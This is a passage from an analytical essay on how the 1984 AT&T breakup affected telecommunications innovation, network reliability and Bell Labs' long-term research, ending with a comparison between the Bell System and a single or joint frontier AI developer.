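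A second case, Standard Oil, makes coincidence less likely, but the evidence is weaker than in the Bell study. Early patent records often omit the owner's name, so the researchers could not identify technologies from Standard Oil's own patents. Instead, they chose technologies in which a patent from the 1930s had the word "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This method may favor technologies that grew after 1911 for other reasons, because the spread of the automobile was greatly increasing demand for gasoline.

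#### Were useful inventions missing before 1984?

In a 2023 summary for the online magazine ProMarket, Schnitzer and Watzinger conclude that the years before the breakup were a period of "missing innovations". They link this to Arrow's point that a monopolist has less to gain from replacing its own products. Foreclosure is a better explanation, because Arrow's argument is about the monopolist and it was other companies that increased their patenting after the breakup.

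Their example of cell phones is also weak. They say Americans could buy them only after the breakup, but commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983, and the FCC had caused much of the delay.

The study's main limitation as evidence about long-term foundational research is that it relies on patents. Nobody can patent a mathematical theory, so a patent count would have missed Shannon's work on information. The increase also began within about two years of the settlement, too soon for most new research programs to have produced results. Companies were probably finishing and protecting work already under way. The study is therefore good evidence that more companies were inventing telecommunications products, but weak evidence about whether anyone was studying difficult problems for twenty years.

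### Equipment after the breakup

The regional companies soon bought more from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) found that the industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because more of its capital went to the more productive factories.

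#### Digital switches

AT&T was late to develop a digital switch for local exchanges. A digital switch handles each call as a stream of numbers, while the first electronic exchanges used a computer to control analog connections. *Advances in Network Technology*, by Sirbu, Greenwald and colleagues, reports that the regional companies had almost no lines on digital switches on 1 January 1984 and more than 36% by 1989. Nationwide, including independent telephone companies, the number of digital exchanges rose from 4,251 in 1985 to 7,381 in 1987, or from 21% to 37% of all exchanges.

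The Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom took about half of the regional companies' business. The price of a digital switch fell from $400–500 a line to $100–200, partly because a new switch stayed in place for twenty to forty years and the manufacturer expected to earn most of its profit from later parts and software. *Efficiency and Productivity*, by Crandall, Nadiri and colleagues, gives a more cautious estimate that inflation-adjusted prices were falling about twice as fast as before the breakup.

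Centrex illustrates how the breakup changed companies' incentives. With this service, the telephone company's exchange handles a business's internal calls, so the business does not need its own switchboard. In the late 1970s AT&T stopped improving Centrex and encouraged customers to take its switchboards instead. After 1984 the regional companies could sell Centrex but could not make switchboards, so they pressed manufacturers for better Centrex features. In 1982, moving a telephone number to another room could take two weeks and cost up to $100. From 1985, customers could begin to make such changes themselves. Centrex then grew by 6.8% a year until 1989.

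Faster deployment sometimes gave customers features they did not need. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of digital switchboards on the promise that they could carry computer data, but buyers seldom used them for this. Sirbu and colleagues think AT&T had been right that separate data equipment would be cheaper. Even so, the regional companies had to offer something comparable to the switchboards to keep their customers.

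#### Optical fiber

Bolter and colleagues reproduce the FCC's estimates of how much fiber the main companies had installed. A fiber-mile is one mile of a single glass strand, so a ten-mile cable with 12 strands contains 120 fiber-miles.

| Thousands of fiber-miles | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major long-distance carriers | 456 | 889 | 1,486 | 1,887 |
| Seven regional Bell companies | 497 | 881 | 1,192 | 1,549 |

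Almost no fiber was in service in 1982. AT&T's new competitors, MCI and Sprint, built national fiber networks, partly because they had few old cables to protect. Gerald Faulhaber, in a comment published with the chapter by Crandall and colleagues, calls this a "binge" that left the country with more capacity than it would need for many years. That may have wasted some money, but the spare capacity also made long-distance competition stronger than many economists had expected. Datta's *Divestiture and its implications for innovation and productivity growth in U.S. telecommunications* reports that AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from 90% in 1984 to less than 45% in 1997.

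### Was it competition or cheaper equipment?

Telephone companies would have installed much of this equipment without a breakup. Nearly all the technologies they introduced in the 1980s were in development before 1984, and Western Electric had spent more than $1 billion on its own digital switch by 1983. Digital electronics were becoming cheaper in every industry. The capacity of fiber systems grew about tenfold every three years, and the cost of that capacity fell at a similar rate. Capacity here measures both how much information a system carried and how far apart its amplifying stations could be.

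The settlement also gave the regional companies a legal reason to modernize. They had to modify or replace many of their old exchanges to give all long-distance carriers equal access, and a new digital switch was often the cheaper choice. The breakup led to this modernization through a court order, and competition alone would not necessarily have the same effect.

The fiber figures give a rough estimate of competition's effect, because the long-distance carriers competed directly while the regional companies had few competitors for local service. From 1985 to 1988, the long-distance carriers' fiber grew by a factor of 4.1 and the regional companies' by a factor of 3.1. If the long-distance carriers' fiber had grown only as fast as the regional companies', they would have had about 1.42 million fiber-miles in 1988 instead of 1.89 million. By this estimate, direct competition would account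 for about a quarter of their 1988 fiber.

That estimate is very uncertain. Fiber was especially useful on long, busy routes, which would make the estimate overstate the effect of competition. On the other hand, the regional companies also faced some competition, since large businesses could bypass them by building private networks. Competition between manufacturers lowered equipment prices for everyone, so falling costs were partly a result of the breakup.

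Competition and the new rules also slowed some things. Sirbu and colleagues think that without an integrated AT&T to set standards, the country took about two years longer to agree on how customers' equipment should connect to new digital telephone lines. The settlement also barred the regional companies from several businesses unless the court gave permission. Elliot Maxwell, replying to Bolter and James McConnaughey, counted 20 requests by Pacific Telesis that the court approved between 1984 and 1987. The delays totaled 4,131 days, or about seven months per request.

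The productivity figures are less favorable than those for patents or equipment. Crandall and colleagues estimate that telecommunications output per unit of labor, capital and materials grew 3.9% a year from 1971 to 1983, but only 3.2% a year from 1984 to 1987. This comparison is not very reliable, because the breakup disrupted the companies' accounts and growth recovered to more than 4% after 1985. Datta also finds that AT&T's average productivity from 1985 to 1994 was below its average in each of the two previous decades.

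The evidence suggests that removing rivals slows deployment. Fiber and digital switches probably spread faster after the breakup than they would have under the old Bell System, though nobody can say by how many years. In 1989 Ian Ross, the president of Bell Labs, told Fortune that the laboratory's ideas were becoming products about 30% faster.

The regional companies modernized rapidly while they still had a near-monopoly on local service. The largest change for them was that they no longer shared an owner with Western Electric and could choose their suppliers. Some of the Bell System's slowness therefore came from its tie to one manufacturer. A monopoly that buys from competing suppliers may deploy new technology quickly.

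### Did faster deployment make the network less reliable?

One of the best-known network failures came several years after the breakup, on 15 January 1990, when AT&T's long-distance network broke down for about nine hours and roughly half of attempted calls failed. AT&T had recently updated the software in its switches. One switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault, and the messages it sent when it returned to service triggered an error that made neighboring switches reset too. The problem spread across the country because all the switches ran the same program, and the duplicate equipment that had made the first electronic exchanges so dependable could not prevent it.

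In June and July 1991, millions of customers in Washington, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and other cities lost local telephone service. The fault was in equipment from an independent supplier, DSC Communications, that passed control signals between exchanges. DSC had changed a few lines of its software and had not repeated the full set of tests because the change was so small.

The 1991 failures are better evidence that competition did harm. The regional companies were adding new signaling systems quickly, partly to win business from large customers, and they depended on a supplier that had skipped a test. Competition is harder to blame for the 1990 failure, because AT&T wrote the software itself, for a signaling network it had begun building before the breakup, and a monopoly could have made the same programming error. Competition also limited the damage in 1990, because MCI's and Sprint's networks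 kept working and some AT&T customers could place calls through them.

New technology created risks under any market structure. A fiber cable carries far more calls than a copper one, so one accident can affect many more people. In January 1991, an AT&T crew removing an old cable in Newark, New Jersey, mistakenly cut a fiber cable and blocked more than half of the long-distance calls to and from New York City.

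It is uncertain whether customers lost service more often after the breakup than under the old Bell System. A few famous failures are not enough to tell. That would require comparable records from before and after 1984, but the FCC began requiring telephone companies to report major outages only in 1992. Faster deployment probably made some failures more likely, and the DSC case shows how.

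## What happened to Bell Labs after the breakup?

Bell Labs kept most of its staff after the breakup, and in 1997 its successor laboratories employed more researchers than Bell Labs had in 1981. But their work had become more short-term by then, and the number of researchers fell sharply after 2000, when the telecommunications industry crashed.

### A new source of money

The license contract ended when the Bell System was broken up on 1 January 1984. The operating companies, now part of seven regional companies, no longer paid AT&T for research. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs and had to support it from the businesses it still owned.

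Arno Penzias, the head of research at Bell Labs, described the new arrangement at a seminar three months later. According to the notes in *Research at Bell* (MIT Research Program on Communications Policy, 1984), AT&T now treated research as a corporate expense and divided the cost among all its businesses, so no single business had much control over the program. Penzias said that Bell Labs would remain "very much the same" except for its size. It had about 18,000 employees, roughly as many as in 1980, and was planning new buildings.

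He also described larger changes. Research had to move faster, because the regional companies would now choose AT&T's equipment only if it was better than a competitor's. AT&T had given away some information while the 1956 decree kept it out of other businesses, but now it would sell or trade that information. Discoveries might appear in patents before scientists published them. Bell Labs was also ending its basic research in economics, mostly on regulation, because AT&T had given up most of its regulated business.

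AT&T at first kept some of its protection after the breakup. It still dominated long distance, and the FCC kept setting its rates by the old cost-based method until 1989, when it began limiting AT&T's prices directly. Under a price limit, a company that spends $1 million less on research keeps the $1 million as profit, so AT&T's managers had a new reason to cut projects with distant benefits.

### Bellcore

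The regional companies set up a jointly owned laboratory, Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. It started with about 7,000 people, most of them from Bell Labs. Irwin Dorros, one of its executives, told the same seminar that about 500 would do applied research and that about 10% of the budget would go to research without a short-term goal. Most of the other work was practical, such as testing equipment, helping set technical standards and writing the regional companies' requirements for manufacturers, including a 1,500-page document on local switches.

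Bellcore studied only fields in which its owners expected to do business. Dorros thought research had been better off before the breakup.

The National Research Council reports that the regional companies agreed to pay for most of their research and development through Bellcore for about the first five to seven years. They later sold Bellcore to SAIC, a technology contractor. Bellcore, which became Telcordia, then had to find other customers and radically changed its research program. Noll (2003), in *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication*, calls Bellcore a failed consortium.

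The regional companies sold their shared laboratory even though they still had few competitors in local service. That is difficult to explain if monopoly by itself leads to long-term research.

One explanation is free-riding, or benefiting from something without paying for it. Suppose a research project costs $7 million and would save each of the seven companies $2 million. Together they would save $14 million, so the project is worthwhile. But any company that paid for it alone would lose $5 million, and each would prefer that the other six pay. The old Bell System did not have this problem, because AT&T collected money from all the operating companies and they all used the results. Bellcore's history therefore suggests that having a single owner for the national network mattered, as well as having captive customers.

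### More researchers, shorter projects

A few years after the breakup, the National Science Foundation asked Noll to find out how it had affected Bell Labs. He added up the staff, budgets and patents of the separate organizations and concluded in 1987 that research and development had come through well, though he saw reasons to worry about the future.

His later figures, which the National Research Council cites, cover Bell Labs and the laboratories that came from it:

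| | 1960 | 1981 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | about 1,000 | about 1,200 | about 1,920 | 1,570 |
| Research and development spending | | $3.2 billion | | $6 billion |

The number of researchers rose by 60% between 1981 and 1997, then fell by 18% over the next four years. The laboratories' spending nearly doubled between 1981 and 2001, but consumer prices did too, so inflation-adjusted spending was about the same in both years.

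Total spending on research and development can rise while long-term research shrinks, because most of the total is development. A company that spends $100 million on research and $900 million on development could cut research to $80 million, raise development to $1,120 million, and report a 20% increase in the total. The number of researchers can be misleading too, because a physicist who gives up a ten-year study of semiconductors to improve next year's optical equipment still counts as a researcher.

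People inside and outside the laboratories told the National Research Council that 80% to 90% of the research had become short-term by the early 2000s. If the same was true of the researchers' time, the 1,570 researchers employed in 2001 included the equivalent of roughly 160 to 310 people doing long-term work. In 1976, basic research took nearly 40% of what Bell Labs spent on basic and applied research together. If the same share of the 1,200 researchers in 1981 did basic research, they numbered about 460. These figures suggest that long-term research lost between a third and two-thirds of its people while the total number of researchers grew. The comparison is rough because "basic" and "long-term" don't mean quite the same thing, and the companies kept no detailed records that would give a better estimate.

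In 1970 industry researchers wrote about 70% of the papers in *IEEE Transactions on Communications*, a leading engineering journal. By 2003 they wrote about 7%. University researchers were publishing more, but that cannot account for the whole drop. If industry's output had stayed the same, other authors would have had to publish about 31 times as many papers as in 1970 to bring its share down to 7%.

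The pattern was similar at two large communications conferences in 2005, where American companies contributed 50 of the 1,352 papers. Lucent's researchers presented six, Telcordia's four, and AT&T's at most one. The National Research Council thought a decline in long-term research was a much more likely explanation than companies choosing to keep more of their results secret or to patent them instead of publishing.

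The scientists at Noll's 2003 workshop agreed that "horizons are getting shorter". They were not neutral, since most of them had worked at Bell Labs or one of its successors and they were asking the government to pay for more research. But the publication figures support their view, which makes it more convincing.

### Lucent and the crash

In 1995, AT&T decided to split off the former Western Electric factories and NCR, a computer company it had bought a few years earlier. The factories became Lucent Technologies in 1996. Lucent received the Bell Labs name and about three-quarters of the lab's researchers, and the rest formed a new laboratory, AT&T Labs.

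The split separated most of the researchers from the company that ran the network. Under the old system, telephone customers paid for research through a company that would use the results for decades. Lucent had to fund research from equipment sales, which rise and fall much more than telephone bills.

If a telephone company expands a $10 billion network by 10% in one year, it buys $1 billion of new equipment. If it expands the network by only 5% the next year, its suppliers' sales to it fall by almost half, even though its own revenue is probably still growing. Lucent spent about 1% of its revenue on Bell Labs research, so a $10 billion fall in annual sales would have cut the research budget by about $100 million.

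At first the arrangement seemed to work well. New telephone and internet companies were buying equipment to build their networks. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, written at the end of the 1990s, describes a "remarkable resurgence" under Lucent after cuts to fundamental science earlier in the decade. It says scores of scientists were still doing basic research.

The telecom boom ended around 2000. Telephone companies had built far more capacity than they needed and were deeply in debt, so they stopped buying equipment. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* (2001) reports that Lucent planned to cut its workforce to 60,000, about half its peak. Bell Labs had about 600 researchers left, half as many as in 1999.

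Some of the missing researchers had moved to Agere Systems, the chip and optical component business that Lucent was spinning off. Agere took 275 former Bell Labs scientists, who might account for almost half of the decline, but it soon laid off about a third of its workforce, including many of those scientists.

The division also made it harder for the remaining scientists to work together. Philip Platzman, a physicist who had been at Bell Labs for 41 years, said that a third of the physics group went to Agere and that Lucent's sale of its fiber business removed another 50 people. If he had an idea about optical fiber, he now had almost nobody nearby to discuss it with and would have to make arrangements with another company.

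AT&T Labs declined too. The National Research Council reports that AT&T cut the labs' funding from nearly $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, as its traditional telephone revenue fell. Several well-known researchers left industry for universities, which offered more stable support.

### The retreat from physics

The French equipment maker Alcatel merged with Lucent in December 2006. The table combines figures from the 2001 article and three later ones: Physics Today's *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (2007), Feder's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008), and Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008).

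| Date | Bell Labs | Physical sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | | 300–400 people in basic research |
| Late 1990s | about 1,200 researchers | about 110 in basic research |
| 2001 | about 600 researchers | about 60 in basic research |
| Early 2007 | 650–700 employees | about 100 researchers |
| 2008 | 850 employees | 4 scientists in the fundamental physics department |

The counts use different definitions, so the rise from 60 to 100 may not mean that Bell Labs hired more physicists. But the long-term decline is too large for these differences to explain.

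Dick Slusher, a physicist who spent 41 years at Bell Labs, told Feder that for the first 30 years the only requirement was to "Do good physics." Managers later asked scientists whether they could help the company, and finally asked them to find work that would attract outside funding. Slusher had left by 2008, so his first 30 years probably ended in the mid-1990s. By his account, then, physicists kept much of their freedom for about a decade after the breakup. In 1985, for example, Steven Chu and his Bell Labs colleagues used lasers to cool atoms to extremely low temperatures, work that later earned Chu a share of a Nobel Prize.

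The company denied that it had given up fundamental research. Gee Rittenhouse, its vice president of research, said that about 20% of the 850 employees were doing undirected research. But most of Bell Labs' work was now closely tied to the business, in optics, networking, wireless communication, mathematics and computer science. Long-term research was still possible without physics, since information theory was mathematics and needed no physics laboratory, but Bell Labs had largely left the field that produced the transistor.

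Nobel Prizes are a poor guide to when the decline began, because a laboratory can keep winning them for decades after it stops doing prize-winning research. Two of the three winners of the 2009 physics prize had done their work at Bell Labs in 1969, according to Physics Today's *Nobel prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009).

### Bell Labs under Nokia

Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent in 2016. Bell Labs is now the research division of an equipment manufacturer that competes around the world, and it works mainly on technology that Nokia may be able to sell. In its report for 2025, Nokia (2026) listed the laboratory's main fields as 6G (the next generation of mobile networks), artificial intelligence, space communication networks and quantum technology.

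Nokia has reorganized the laboratory twice since late 2025. Nokia (2025) announced that it would place Bell Labs in a new Technology and AI Organization from 1 October. In June 2026 Guru Parulkar, a networking researcher who had worked at Stanford and Intel, became head of the laboratory. According to Converge Digest's *Guru Parulkar Takes Helm of Nokia Bell Labs Research* (2026), Nokia was also combining its two research groups, one for core research and one for solutions such as software and automation.

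Nokia does not publish the number of staff at Bell Labs, so its size is uncertain. In August 2026 Marcus Weldon, who was president of Bell Labs until 2021, wrote that its staff had fallen to nearly half of the 1,200 it had during his tenure. He called a cut of that size in five years "shocking and unprecedented", according to Fierce Network's *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts*. Nokia's total workforce fell by only 10% between 2023 and 2025, from 86,700 to 78,000.

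Weldon's figure is a guess based on what he saw on LinkedIn, as The Mobile Network's *Nokia rejects criticism from former Bell Labs President* (2026) explains. Nokia gave neither publication a number. It replied that Bell Labs "remains a deeply important part of Nokia" and was entering a new chapter under Parulkar.

Weldon also said that a senior Nokia executive had claimed the laboratory had produced nothing notable in the last 15 years. The Mobile Network disagrees, citing massive MIMO, a method that uses large groups of antennas to serve many mobile users at once. Thomas Marzetta led the work at Bell Labs, and it became an important part of 5G networks. Bell Labs can therefore still develop ideas that affect a whole industry, though this one was close to its owner's main business.

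Bell Labs is due to leave Murray Hill, its headquarters for most of its history, for a smaller building in New Brunswick, New Jersey, by 2028.

Nokia spent €4.86 billion on research and development in 2025, or 24% of sales, while the Bell System spent about 2.8% of its revenue in the mid-1960s. Much of the difference comes from the type of business, since Nokia sells equipment and the Bell System mainly sold telephone service. Despite the higher percentage, Nokia's spending does not support anything like the old program in physics.

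### Why did long-term research decline?

Bell Labs declined after the 1984 breakup, though not continuously. The number of researchers rose until 1997, and physics recovered somewhat in the late 1990s. The lost funding clearly contributed to the decline, and many former Bell Labs scientists blame the breakup. Anthony Tyson, an astrophysicist who worked there for 37 years, told Physics Today that the laboratory produced its science because a monopoly owned it, and that it had gone downhill continuously since 1984.

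Rob Calderbank, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, argued in a comment on Noll's workshop report that the Bell System's guaranteed return on investment encouraged research, because the company earned more when it invested more. But this was true of its investment in equipment, not of research paid for through the license contract.

Competition gradually took away AT&T's ability to pass research costs on to customers. Long-distance prices fell quickly as rivals won more of the market. Calderbank's other argument fits these years better. He said that carrying calls and data had become a commodity business, in which customers mostly choose the cheapest supplier, and that such businesses cannot support much long-term research.

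Managers made the situation worse. Noll thinks AT&T made perhaps the biggest strategic mistake of all time in 1982, when it kept Western Electric and gave up its profitable local companies because it believed its future was in computers. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Lucent with improperly recording more than $1 billion in revenue in 2000. But Lucent's managers cannot be the main cause of the decline in research, because AT&T Labs was under different management and its research budget fell by more than half.

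#### Companies that nobody broke up

Other large companies also did less science during this period. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, found that the number of papers published by company scientists declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. The value companies gained from scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents stayed about the same.

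Bell Labs would probably have lost some of its basic research even without the breakup. IBM, Xerox and General Electric also cut back, though no court divided them. Physics Today reported in 2008 that Motorola, an important rival in mobile telephones, had reorganized its physical research laboratories around projects with horizons of up to five years.

*Killing the Golden Goose* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, links the trend to globalization and to companies' narrower range of businesses. It finds less evidence that companies simply stopped publishing or that science became less useful for invention.

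The second explanation overlaps with the breakup and fits Nelson's argument about the advantages of broad companies. AT&T lost its local networks in 1984 and its factories in 1996. Lucent then gave up its business telephone systems, its chips and its optical fiber. After each separation, the company that employed the scientists could use a smaller share of what they might discover. The breakup was the first of these separations, but the companies chose the later ones themselves.

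Universities and start-up companies took over some of the work. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that they only partly replace the great corporate laboratories, which could bring many disciplines together to solve a large technical problem. Universities may now produce more science, but companies have more difficulty turning it into products. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents had become less likely to build on novel science, and that this correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research, especially in the physical sciences. The correlation does not prove that the withdrawal was the cause.

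The federal government had spent relatively little on telecommunications research, arguably because the Bell System was already paying for it. The National Research Council found that federal funding did not increase to replace what industry cut.

Watzinger and Schnitzer tried to separate the breakup's effect on patents from the general trend, but economists have not done the same for long-term research. Doing so would require comparing research topics and project lengths at Bell Labs with those at IBM, General Electric and similar companies before and after 1984. Without that comparison, the most likely account is that the breakup left Bell Labs vulnerable to cuts, the crash determined when the largest cuts came, and the general decline of corporate science made a recovery unlikely.

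### What the delay implies

The number of researchers peaked 13 years after the breakup, and Lucent made its steepest cuts about four years later. A company with competitors therefore kept a large research organization going for more than a decade without the license contract, so guaranteed payments from telephone customers were not essential to Bell Labs' survival from year to year.

The breakup could still have harmed research despite the delay. AT&T still had most of the long-distance market in the 1980s, so it lost its monopoly income slowly. Its research managers had built their careers under the old system and probably tried to preserve it. Long-term research also began to shrink before the total number of researchers did, with cuts to fundamental science in the early 1990s.

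The old system's main advantage may have been that it protected research in bad years. During the Depression, Bell Labs cut its working week by about 27%, whereas Lucent's Bell Labs lost half of its researchers between 1999 and 2001. Those who remained could not easily rebuild groups that had taken decades to assemble. The comparison is only approximate, because the two downturns were different and some of Lucent's scientists moved to Agere. But a research program that takes twenty years is likely to go through at least one severe downturn, and a company that can pay for it only in good years may have to end the program before it produces anything.

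## Does an AI developer without rivals resemble the Bell System?

No AI company is in the Bell System's position today, because all of them have rivals and none has customers who must pay for its research. A joint frontier project would come closer, because its founders could give it a protected budget and ban competing projects in their own countries. Two other conditions would be harder to copy. AT&T paid for many of its own failures, and no foreign company could take its telephone customers.

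### Who thinks a single developer would be more careful?

*An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes one of the clearest versions of the argument. It proposes that the United States and allied democracies together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It argues that even a short monopoly would give the developer "breathing space" to slow down once AI rapidly speeds up AI research, and that being able to pause for just a few months at a time could be very valuable. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI do what people intend. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, an organization that several governments set up in 1964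 to run communications satellites, and does not mention Bell Labs.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed a similar hope in Abram's *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, a 2026 interview. He said that ideally the best scientists would have built AGI together, making sure they understood each step. This might have taken ten or twenty years longer, but people could have benefited in the meantime from narrower systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He compared this approach to CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund.

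Hassabis once considered a plan in which one laboratory would develop AGI for humanity and release it only when it was safe, according to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of his biographer Sebastian Mallaby's account. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 made that implausible. Hassabis now describes Google as "only one actor" alongside five or six other leading developers and the Chinese laboratories, Fortune (2026) reports. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other major developer agreed. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

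People at other companies also want to slow the race but do not think they can do it alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

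These people share the premise of the Bell Labs argument but don't use Bell Labs as evidence. The blog essay *Do Not Disturb My Circles* does. It counts ten Nobel Prizes for Bell Labs under the monopoly and one after the breakup, and says Hassabis warned of the same kind of commercial pressure. Nobel Prizes are a poor measure of this change. The essay's estimate that the computing to train AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million is more useful. The figure excludes salaries and failed experiments, but it suggests that some valuable long-term research is cheap compared with an AI company's other spending, as it was at AT&T.

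Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that competition is producing rapid progress and that utility-style regulation of a single AI company "would be a disaster". They want many companies to make large bets because nobody can predict which technical approach will work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralizing development would probably do more harm than good. Neither paper bases its case on Bell Labs, but the history gives Goldstein and Salib some support, since Bell Labs spent decades on the waveguide and another company made the fiber that replaced it.

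### Six conditions compared

| Condition | Bell System | Today's AI companies | Joint frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive customers | Yes, in most of the country | No | Partly, if members ban rival projects |
| Cost levy approved by regulators | Yes | No | Yes, through members' contributions |
| Capped return | Yes, though AT&T sometimes earned more | No | Yes, by treaty |
| Owner that pays for its own failures | To a large extent | In part | In part |
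| Limits on entering other markets | Yes, from 1956 until the breakup | No | Yes, by treaty |
| No foreign rival in its home market | Yes, for most of its history | No | Only if rivals join or members can keep them out |

#### Captive customers

AI customers can switch suppliers easily, and competitors catch up quickly. Goldstein and Salib report that the price of OpenAI's most capable public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) over about eight months in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent just over $5 million training a model that was much better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million a year or two earlier. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible.

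Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a competitor about $125 million in two years. A rival telephone company had no comparable advantage, because it had to run its own wires to every customer. A private AI monopoly would therefore probably not last long without legal protection.

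An AI developer without rivals could still emerge. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash in the AI industry could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals. A company that gained a monopoly this way would have more captive customers but none of the regulation that AT&T faced as a monopoly.

Governments could protect a joint project from rivals. Forethought's draft treaty would stop member countries from training any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved. But if the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, matching a model trained at that limit would take only about an eighth as many operations two years later. The project would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting more computers to preserve its monopoly.

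#### A secure levy or revenue and investors

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported in November. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. In 1956 the Bell telephone companies kept about 14 cents of each dollar of revenue after operating expenses and taxes. The measures differ because adjusted figures leave out some costs, but the gap is still very large. Customers paid for Bell Labs, while OpenAI relies on investors and its cash reserves for more than half of its spending.

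Investors accept such losses because they expect rapid growth, and rapid growth makes delay expensive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos that his company's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. If a company growing at that rate falls three months behind schedule, its revenue on any given date is about 44% lower than it would have been. The Bell System's revenue took roughly a decade to double, so the same delay would have reduced its revenue by about 2%.

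The pressure extends beyond the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A slowdown could therefore hurt the savings of many people who have never invested directly in an AI company, and a government would have to consider that.

Long-term research by itself would be affordable. At the Bell System's mid-1960s rate of about 0.3% of revenue, OpenAI would have spent $30 million on research in the third quarter. The expensive part of waiting is paying for data centers and staff while no new product brings in money.

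Member governments could cover these costs with fixed contributions, which would work much like the license contract. Under Forethought's plan, members would instead invest in the project and share the profits in proportion to their investment. This might persuade more countries to join, but it would also give them a reason to want products early. If the aim is patience, contributions with no financial return would be better.

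#### A capped return

No regulator limits an AI company's profits. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns voluntarily, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, but it dropped the cap when it reorganized in October 2025.

Competition can also keep profits low, but it doesn't make them secure. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue and keep $100 billion, or 1%, as profit. If prices then fell by 2% and costs stayed the same, each company would lose $100 billion. AT&T's permitted return was also modest, but regulators generally set prices to preserve it.

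A treaty could cap the return on a joint project, which would reduce the reward for releasing a model early. The FCC's experience suggests that the cap would be hard to enforce exactly. Governments might also still hurry for military reasons.

#### Who pays when something goes wrong?

This condition matters most for safety, because AT&T was most careful with equipment that it would have to repair at its own expense, such as ocean cables. AI companies have some of the same incentive. They usually run their models in data centers they control, so a failure can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, and they can withdraw a faulty model. If they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they lose that control because anyone can keep a copy.

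The worst harms would fall mainly on people other than the developer. If criminals used a model to build a biological weapon, the damage could be many times what the developer could pay. A joint project would reduce this problem somewhat, since its owners would be governments whose own citizens were at risk. But people in other countries would be at risk too, and the officials who approved a release would not personally pay for the damage.

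#### Limits on other markets

The 1956 consent decree largely confined AT&T to regulated communications. AI companies have no such restriction, and the leading ones sell software for uses ranging from programming to medical research. Google can also put its models into its search engine and other products.

A treaty could limit a joint project to training models. Forethought suggested in 2024 that many companies could then adapt those models and compete to sell access to them. This would prevent some foreclosure, because the project would have no products of its own to favor. But Forethought also noted that such rules would be easier to reverse than real competition, since the project could survive without following them.

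#### Foreign rivals

A foreign company could not offer New Yorkers local telephone service without wires in New York, but a foreign AI developer can serve them over the internet. If its model is open-weight, meaning the weights are public, they can also run a copy on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

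A joint project could ban foreign models in its members' markets, but copies of open-weight models would be hard to remove. The project also could not stop an outside government from developing AI for military use.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is probably the closest recent parallel to the Bell System, because it used the profits from one dominant business to pay for AI research that had no early payoff. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general internet search. He found that it handled about 90% of searches and paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta also cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company could significantly lower the quality of its search results without losing search revenue, which is fairly close to having captive customers.

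Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Abram says Hassabis agreed to sell because Google promised to let him focus on science. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and the next year AlphaFold made its breakthrough in predicting protein structures. In 2017, other Google researchers published the transformer, the design that modern chatbots use. On these facts, a firm with a secure income did pay for foundational research.

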